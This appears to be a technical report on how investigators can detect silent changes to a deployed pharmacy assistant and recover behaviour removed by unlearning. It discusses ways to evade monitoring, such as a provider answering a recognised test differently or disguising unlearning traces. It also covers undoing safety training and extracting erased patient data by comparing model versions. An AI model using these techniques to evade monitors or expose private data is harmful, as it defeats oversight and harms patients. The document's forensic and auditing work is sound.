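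Better-chosen prompts make it easier to detect a substitute model that supplies only some of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses prompts that ask for random numbers or short random strings, because models show distinctive patterns in their responses to such requests. When a substitute supplied 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers, the method typically needed about 64, 32, 16 or 8 answers, respectively, to detect it. In a stricter test, with 80 answers and a 30% share, it detected the substitute 85% of the time with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. But this result excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart. A patched model closely resembles its predecessor, so those two could easily be just as hard to distinguish.

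### Watching probabilities and near-ties

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to detect changes with the single-letter prompt "x". They request one token of output several times, average the logarithm of each candidate token's probability, and repeat the process later. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the earlier and later averages. If one token's average moves from −0.7 to −0.9 and another's from −1.2 to −1.1, the statistic is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. Shuffling the "earlier" and "later" labels among the responses shows how often chance would produce a value this large.

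At GPT-4.1 prices, checking every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test from *Model Equality Testing*. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A step of training with a small adapter was much harder to detect because, in one small model, it changed the weights only about 1/3,000 as much. The pharmacy company may well have used an adapter for its patch, though a real patch would involve many more than one step.

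The bigger problem is access to token probabilities, which only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned. Cai and colleagues reported that Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock did not return them as of March 2025. Providers can also make the checks more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter.

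*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), from much the same team, describes a second method that needs only the model's output text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding differences can lead to either token, and a tiny change in the weights can make one of them permanently more likely. To find these prompts, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial services.

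Each later check collects three answers to each of five border inputs. If both tokens are equally likely, the three answers to an input match by chance 25% of the time, but this happens for all five inputs at once only about 0.1% of the time. With hourly checks, that would still cause about nine false alarms a year, so in live monitoring Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In controlled tests, the method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 90% of the time.

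Border inputs for one model are mostly useless for another, so someone has to find them while the old model is still running. An expert who arrives on day 200, after the old model has stopped running, cannot find them.

### A daily check on the pharmacy assistant

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test simple enough to follow by hand. The tester asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compares how often it picks each option in new and stored answers. With 1,000 stored answers to each of five prompts and 50 new ones, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for four commercial models. More than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct, but this average covers 15 substitute models for every honest service, so it is a poor guide to false alarms. The researchers set the false alarm rate at a nominal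 5%. They tested swaps between different models but not small patches.

Suppose a hospital chain that uses the pharmacy assistant started a similar check a month before the incident. One of its five prompts asks the assistant to pick A, B or C at random. The stored reference has 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs. At six every evening the chain collects 50 new answers to each prompt and calculates Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

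χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected,

over the three options in both the reference and the new sample. The expected counts come from pooling the two. On day 3 the assistant picks A 17 times, B 22 times and C 11 times. Pooling gives 617 As in 1,050 answers, so the expected number in a sample of 50 is 29.4. The expected numbers of Bs and Cs are 15.3 and 5.3. The chain then adds up the results for all five prompts, each of which has three options:

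| Day | A, B and C in 50 answers | χ² for this prompt | Total for five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31, 14, 5 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 28, 17, 5 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 17, 22, 11 | 15.0 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 19, 21, 10 | 10.7 | 47.9 |

If nothing has changed, the total averages about 10. At the usual 5% significance level, daily checks would produce about 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the chain divides 5% by 365 and accepts a risk of 0.014% a day, which puts the threshold for the total at about 35. The total on day 3 is far above that, so the patch must have gone live between six o'clock on day 2 and six o'clock on day 3. The A, B or C prompt alone would not have been enough, because chance would produce a value of 15.0 about 0.055% of the time, which is above the daily limit of 0.014%.

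The threshold accounts only for the variation in the assistant's answers that comes from the software picking words at random. Answers also vary with the service's load and hardware, so the chain should use the first month to measure how much the total normally varies, and raise the threshold if necessary. At the prices Miao and colleagues report, the checks would cost between $1 and $18 a year.

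A monitor can also handle repeated testing by accumulating evidence across checks. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, do this with e-values, numbers that average at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. In the simplest version, the monitor multiplies each day's e-value into a running product. If each e-value still averages at most 1 given the earlier results, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when nothing has changed, however long the checks continue. This method suits small, lasting changes. In their tests, a new model, new serving software or compression triggered an alarm at the next check, while lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

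The size of the jump in the table is invented, and a narrow patch might hardly affect how the assistant picks letters. The chain should therefore add some border inputs and about 20 dosing questions a day. The dosing questions would be more likely to reveal a patch to dosing advice, though somebody would have to grade the answers.

### What else can cause a jump

A jump shows that the service changed, but the weights may be the same. Miao and colleagues changed the instructions and settings around four models but left the models themselves in place. Major changes, such as a new persona or an instruction to prefer the last option, triggered the alarm every time for GPT-6 Sol. Even a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit sometimes triggered it for other models.

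Hardware and compression can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of companies hosting the same open model. When Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. A month earlier, almost every check of Kimi K2 on another host, DeepInfra, had registered a change, while the same model had stayed stable on its developer's own service. An outside observer could infer very little from a jump on day 3 on a service as unstable as DeepInfra's.

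The pattern of the change can suggest what to investigate first:

| Pattern in the daily record | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Only dosing answers change, and many now use the same fixed sentence | A new filter |
| Dosing answers and letter choices both change | Fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a different model |
| Other products built on the same supplier's model change that day | An update by the supplier |
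| Old and new patterns appear side by side | A gradual rollout, or routing between two models |

These clues are not conclusive, because a supplier's update and the company's own patch could happen on the same day, and a well-made filter might not use a fixed sentence. Traces of unlearning in the model's output could support one explanation, but they are faint in small models, and recomputing the answers would require the weights.

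### What an outside record is good for

An outside record is most reliable for dating a change, using evidence the company does not control. If the company says it changed the assistant only on day 3, but the record shows a second jump on day 11, the day after the claim letter, the claimant knows to ask about day 11. The record would contradict a statement that the service had stayed the same, but not a statement that nobody had changed the weights.

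A dated jump can also justify a request for the internal versions, because the claimant can show it without internal access. The claimant can ask for the versions that ran on days 2 and 3, the deployment log between them, and any changes to prompts, filters or hardware. An informal request may not be enough. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues found 37 likely changes while monitoring 189 services for more than four months. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

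The absence of a jump is weaker evidence, because the patch may have been too narrow for the prompts to detect. Deleting a backup does not change the public service either, so outside monitoring cannot show whether the company still has the old weights.

The stored answers may be more useful than the alarm. If the chain asked 20 dosing questions a day for 100 days before the patch, it would have 2,000 answers from the old assistant, about 40 of them dangerous. These answers would be independent evidence of the 2% failure rate even if the company had deleted its own logs.

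### Who could keep watch

An injured patient will almost never have collected answers in advance, so someone else has to collect them routinely. Leshin and colleagues already run a public service, Stability Arena, which typically checks models every few hours with 800 short requests and publishes the changes it finds. It covers models that anyone can buy access to. For a pharmacy assistant behind a customer login, a hospital chain, a pharmacists' association or a medicines regulator would have to run the checks.

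Contracts can restrict outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitive use broadly enough to discourage it. They propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Until one exists, a journalist with an ordinary account faces more legal risk than a regulator with inspection powers.

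The monitor should hash and timestamp each day's answers, because the company may later question when they were collected. The monitor should also send its questions from several ordinary customer accounts and vary the wording of some of them. Otherwise a company that recognised the daily test could keep the old model running just to answer it.

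## Recovering behaviour from an altered model

If the pharmacy company overwrote the incident version and nobody finds another copy, the experts can still try to make the patched assistant give dangerous doses again. They have a fair chance, because many ways of removing content from a model leave much of it in the weights. Proving that the old behaviour came back is harder, because the experts might have taught it to the model themselves.

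### Why removed content often survives

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that a small change to the weights near a model's output can make an answer far less likely while leaving the earlier layers almost unchanged. The usual training objective does not encourage deeper changes, because the forget loss is low once the unwanted answer is unlikely, and the retain loss discourages changes that might disturb other answers.

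In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birth cities of 108 invented people, then trained them to forget 48 of the cities while keeping the lower layers frozen. The content was certain to survive because those layers still processed every name exactly as before. Yet the models gave the right city about as rarely as reference models that had never learned it. Questions alone could not reveal the difference, but simple classifiers that read the models' activations could.

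Standard unlearning methods often have a similar effect. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer's activations to write out the supposedly forgotten content. On three common benchmarks, it found that the methods mostly left the content in the activations and made the output insensitive to it.

### Training that brings facts back

If an expert retrains a model on the removed facts, they will return, but this doesn't show that the model had retained them, since the training supplied them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by testing the model on facts left out of the retraining. They applied three unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, retrained it on 628 of the removed facts, and tested it on 157 others that nobody could guess from those 628.

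Accuracy on facts from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, returned to at least 88% of what the unaltered model achieved after the same retraining. But for the birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning, accuracy recovered to less than 35% of the unaltered model's level with two of the three methods. Little had survived, since guessing among four options would get a quarter of the questions right. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) likewise reports that audits recovered little about TOFU's invented authors but much more about real people and subjects. If the pharmacy assistant's fault came from the company's own fine-tuning, the patch may have removed more of it than the 88% figure suggests.

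Even training on harmless text can undo an alteration. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied the Zephyr model, which originally answered 64.4% of questions on dangerous biology correctly. The paper compared the unlearning methods RMU and NPO with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse such questions.

| Accuracy on dangerous biology | RMU | NPO | Safety training |
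|---|---|---|---|
| After the alteration | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing one direction in each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Ten harmless examples cannot teach a model to answer hundreds of questions about pathogens, so the knowledge must have been there already.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They used gradient ascent to remove text from a 6-billion-parameter model 100 times in succession, which cut its accuracy on the removed text from 78.9% to 9.1%. Brief fine-tuning on that text raised it to 80.0%. The fine-tuning may have retaught the removed text, but it also restored accuracy on other text that it did not include, which had fallen from 65.5% to 6.2% and returned to 65.0%.

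### Recovery without retraining

The last row of the table comes from a method that leaves the weights alone. Łucki and colleagues averaged the difference between the altered and original models' activations on text about the removed subject. This gave them a direction r in each layer, which they then subtracted from the activations h while the model ran:

h′ = h − (h · r) r,

where r has length one. If r is (1, 0), for example, activations of (7, 2) become (0, 2). The pharmacy experts have no original model to compare with, but Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that does not need one.

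A 2026 replication tried this on six altered versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It recovered between 19% and 64% of the lost accuracy in four of them, depending on the unlearning method, and found no confirmed recovery in the other two. The 64% came from a model altered with NPO. That model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its better multiple-choice score was hard to interpret. Among RMU models, only 40–47% of the sampled answers that changed came with reasoning that supported the correct option. Experts should therefore read what the recovered model writes as well as count correct answers.

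Compressing a model can also bring content back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent and NPO on models trained on news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When these methods were combined with a step to protect the model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, which rose to 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

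The explanation is rounding. A simple form of compression rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of

Δ = largest weight in the group / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, and the unlearning changed another weight from 0.23 to 0.21. With four bits, Δ is 0.1 and both values become 0.2, so the compressed model is the same as if nobody had altered that weight. With eight bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct. Compression therefore works best when the company made very small changes to the weights, as engineers often do to avoid damaging a model.

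The experts could compress the patched assistant in minutes, and nobody could accuse them of teaching it anything. Compression can also cause new mistakes, so they should compress a model without the fault in the same way and compare the two. A failed attempt proves little, because in the study by Xu and colleagues, retraining restored models whose performance had collapsed, while compression and special prompts did not.

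### Asking the same question many times

A model altered to withhold a fact may still reveal it occasionally. If each reply has a 1% chance of revealing the fact, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 128 replies reveals it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this effect on the TOFU benchmark. For a model altered with the unlearning method NPO, the share of questions where at least one reply revealed the answer rose from 20.6% with one reply to 74.5% with 128.

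These figures are less damning when compared with those of a model never trained on the invented authors. Its share rose from 16.9% to 62.2%, because with enough attempts it often guessed correctly. Only the remaining gap of 12 percentage points between the two models suggests that NPO failed to remove some of the information. The results also depend on the settings, since extra replies revealed hardly anything more when the software chose only among the most probable words.

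A score far below that of a model that never learned the facts is also suspicious, because a model without that knowledge would not be expected to avoid the correct answers so consistently. The method proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues kept the share at 4.1% even with 128 replies. Kaleem found such low scores in every altered model that met the study's standard for successful forgetting. Even in the mildest case, the forgotten answer was typically about 2,400 times less likely than in a reference model.

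A company could disguise such signs. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) lowered the scores of the answers the model was meant to forget by a fixed amount and left the knowledge in place. In 12 of 45 cases, the resulting model passed all their tests that relied only on outputs. Experts should therefore retrain the model if they can.

### What resists recovery

Some alterations do go deep enough that retraining recovers little or nothing. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 public models altered with eight methods to forget some of TOFU's authors. In 85% of them, the middle layers still pointed to the forgotten authors more often than those of a model that had never learned about them. But when Song and colleagues retrained a selection of the models on some of the authors and tested them on others, the results varied widely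 even within one method. With RMU, none of the forgotten answers returned in the most deeply altered models, compared with about 70% in the shallowly altered ones. With a form of gradient ascent, the figures were 2.5% and 80%. Experts therefore can't predict whether they will succeed just from knowing which method the company used.

Measuring the traces in the middle layers helped to predict how quickly a model would recover, but predictions of which facts would return were no better than chance. The pharmacy experts could use such a measurement to decide whether a relearning test is worth attempting, but not to predict whether the model would recover the dose for a particular drug.

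Damaging the whole model also prevents recovery. When Xu and colleagues used a higher learning rate, accuracy on the removed text fell to zero and retraining raised it only to 2.1%, but accuracy on everything else was almost as low. They found one seemingly permanent removal that left most other abilities intact. It changed only the most influential weights, and accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5%. However, they retrained that model on unrelated data, and retraining on the removed text itself might have restored more.

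Other approaches resist recovery because they keep the unwanted material out of the final weights:

- **Retraining without the data.** This leaves nothing to recover, but it takes far more computation than an ordinary patch unless the company only has to repeat its own fine-tuning.
- **Filtering before training.** In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of later training on such text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, but a developer has to do it before training. The models could also still use dangerous information if a prompt supplied it.
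- **Distillation into a fresh model.** In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate an altered one. The new model copied the altered model's behaviour without acquiring the hidden ability. A variant that adds noise to the old weights instead of starting afresh can be as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. They tested it on small language and arithmetic tasks.

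Methods with mathematical guarantees are another option. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a test for whether particular examples were in the training data. The results give a minimum for ε, which measures how far an unlearned model may differ from one trained without those examples. The minimum was very small for methods with proven guarantees, including one that rewinds to an earlier checkpoint and continues training without the removed data. It was large for gradient ascent and for simply fine-tuning on the remaining data. The rewinding method requires the company to keep old checkpoints, which an investigator would also want.

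The company patched the model within hours on day 3, so it is unlikely to have retrained or distilled the whole model. But it could have repeated the fine-tuning, in which case the experts may find nothing to recover.

### When two versions expose the removed data

Exact unlearning protects the removed data only if nobody can compare the new model with the old one. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes how an attacker can use the old model's output probabilities to guide the new one towards text that only the old model had learned. Suppose both models complete a sentence about a patient's diagnosis:

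| Next word | Old model | Retrained model | Old divided by new |
|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | 30% | 32% | 0.9 |
| lupus | 12% | 0.5% | 24 |

One attack recovers removed text by comparing the model from before unlearning with the model from after it. For example, the old model alone would suggest that a patient had asthma, but the comparison suggests lupus, because removing the patient's record made that word 24 times less likely. The attack also filters out implausible words. In some tests, it doubled the rate of successful extraction, and it worked on a simulated set of medical diagnoses. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* also warns that comparing the two versions can make it easier to find out what somebody wanted removed.

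When a company preserves an old model as evidence, a patient whose data it erased could be more exposed than before if outsiders can query both the old model and the altered one. The company should keep the old model sealed, and experts who need both should work on an isolated machine under a confidentiality order. The experts should also avoid publishing detailed output probabilities from the two models side by side.

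### A relearning test fit for court

To judge whether a removed behaviour returns unusually fast in a relearning test, the experts need something to compare it with. Deeb and Roger point out that when a fact returns after a certain number of steps, an examiner cannot tell from that number alone whether the model had hidden the fact or lost it. The experts therefore have to give a reference model exactly the same training.

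Kaleem's results show why this test is worth running even after other tests have found nothing. After Kaleem altered one of the small models with NPO or RMU, classifiers could barely find the forgotten cities in its activations. But when fine-tuned on half of the forgotten people, the altered model improved more on the other half than the reference model did. In random comparisons between the two models, the altered one improved more 82% of the time after RMU and about 60% after NPO, where 50% would mean no difference. The NPO result is weak, and Kaleem ran the test against only one reference model.

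One reference is risky because training involves chance. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt their reference models, the probability of an individual answer commonly changed by a factor of up to about 2.5, and by much more in one family of models. For the pharmacy assistant, a sound test could work like this:

1. The experts hash the patched weights before they reveal what they will test. Otherwise the company could train the model to pass. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower their score on the internal measurement, the score fell, but the share of facts that later returned rose from 28% to 39%.
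2. They build 19 reference models. Each starts from the same base model and goes through the company's original fine-tuning without the suspected bad examples, followed by the same patch. Only the random choices in training differ.
3. They choose the training data. Harmless text on another subject is safest. Alternatively, they could use some of the bad dosing answers and test the models on different drugs.
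4. They write down the learning rate, the number of steps, the test questions, the definition of a dangerous dose and the result that will count as recovery. Both sides receive the document before the first run.
5. They train all 20 models identically and test each one every ten steps, with graders who do not know which model is which.

Training the reference models would take little compute. If the original fine-tuning used 50 million tokens, each would take about 100 minutes on one data-centre chip, and all 19 would take less than a day and a half. Grading is harder because, with 1,000 questions at each of 20 checks, the 20 models would produce 400,000 answers. Software could compare the doses in those answers with the licensed maximum, and pharmacists could check a sample.

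Suppose the agreed measure is the first check at which at least ten of the 1,000 answers are dangerous. That is half of the 2% failure rate in the logs. If the patched assistant had never had the fault, it would be just another model of the same kind, with a one in 20 chance of getting there first. The experts could therefore treat a first place as significant at the usual 5% level. These invented results show how much depends on the references:

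| What is really happening | Patched assistant | 19 reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of the old fault remain | 30 steps | The fastest takes 110 steps, and most never get there in 200 |
| The new training causes the fault | 30 steps | 20 to 60 steps |
| The new training causes the fault, but the references have had no pharmacy training | 30 steps | None gets there in 200 steps |
| Traces remain, but the references have the same hidden fault | 30 steps | 20 to 50 steps |

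The test works in the first two rows. In the third, the experts would wrongly conclude that they had recovered the old fault, because the references decline dosing questions for unrelated reasons. In the fourth, they would miss a real trace, which could happen if the fault came from the base model that all 20 share. From the numbers alone, the experts could not distinguish the first row from the third or the second from the fourth. They also need to know how the references were trained, which requires the company's fine-tuning data and a precise account of the patch. If the company has lost these too, the experts can use a similar public model as a reference, but the result will be much weaker.

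A model that certainly had the fault is also useful for comparison. The experts could train one of the reference models to give dangerous doses, patch it as the company did, and run the same test on it. If the test misses the fault in that model, finding nothing in the company's model is little evidence that the fault was never there.

Too few questions can also decide a test's outcome in advance. Yang and Yeung compared four forgotten facts with four that the models had never learned. Even if all four forgotten facts ranked above the others, that would happen by chance 1 time in 70. Because they were testing up to 20 altered models at once, they needed a probability below 1 in 400, so the test could not have rejected any of the 820 models, however poorly the forgetting had worked. With 16 never-learned facts, the lowest possible probability was 1 in 4,845, and the test rejected 498 models.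 Adding questions about never-learned facts takes almost no extra work, so the experts should include plenty.

### From facts to tendencies

Most of this research concerns facts, whereas the pharmacy assistant's fault was a tendency. The closest evidence comes from Łucki and colleagues, who tested safety training that taught a model to refuse certain questions. They undid most of its effect by training the model on ten harmless examples. Similar training might undo a patch that teaches an assistant to be careful about doses.

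However, it is easier to create a tendency by accident than a fact. No amount of training on historical dates will teach a model an invented person's birthday. But as emergent misalignment shows, bad examples in one field can cause bad behaviour in many others. If the experts train the assistant on dangerous doses of antibiotics and it then gives dangerous doses of painkillers, a model that never had the fault might well do the same after the same training. They should therefore rely mainly on harmless, unrelated data when they test for a tendency. Even this data can weaken the safety training of a model without the fault, so the reference models must have had the same safety training as the assistant.

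Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method does not extend to broad abilities such as coding, because an examiner cannot easily divide them into independent parts. Carelessness about doses is also hard to divide in this way, so their 88% recovery rate does not indicate how likely an examiner is to recover the assistant's fault.

### What a recovered behaviour proves

If the patched assistant clearly outpaces good references, the experts can say that traces of the fault remained in its weights. This would contradict a claim that the assistant had never been prone to such errors, although the experts would still have to rule out the patch itself as the cause. If they recover nothing, the fault may never have existed, or the patch may have removed it thoroughly.

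A relearning test would replace only part of the lost evidence, because it cannot establish how often the incident version failed. The assistant might give dangerous doses in 1% of conversations after 30 steps of training, 2% after 45 and 6% after 100. An expert who stopped at 45 steps would match the logged rate of 2%, but only because of when they chose to stop.

The test also cannot establish what the assistant told a particular pharmacist. Training changes the wording of answers and may change the doses in them. If the parties disagree about whether the assistant recommended 5 or 50 milligrams, they need the log or the pharmacist's record.
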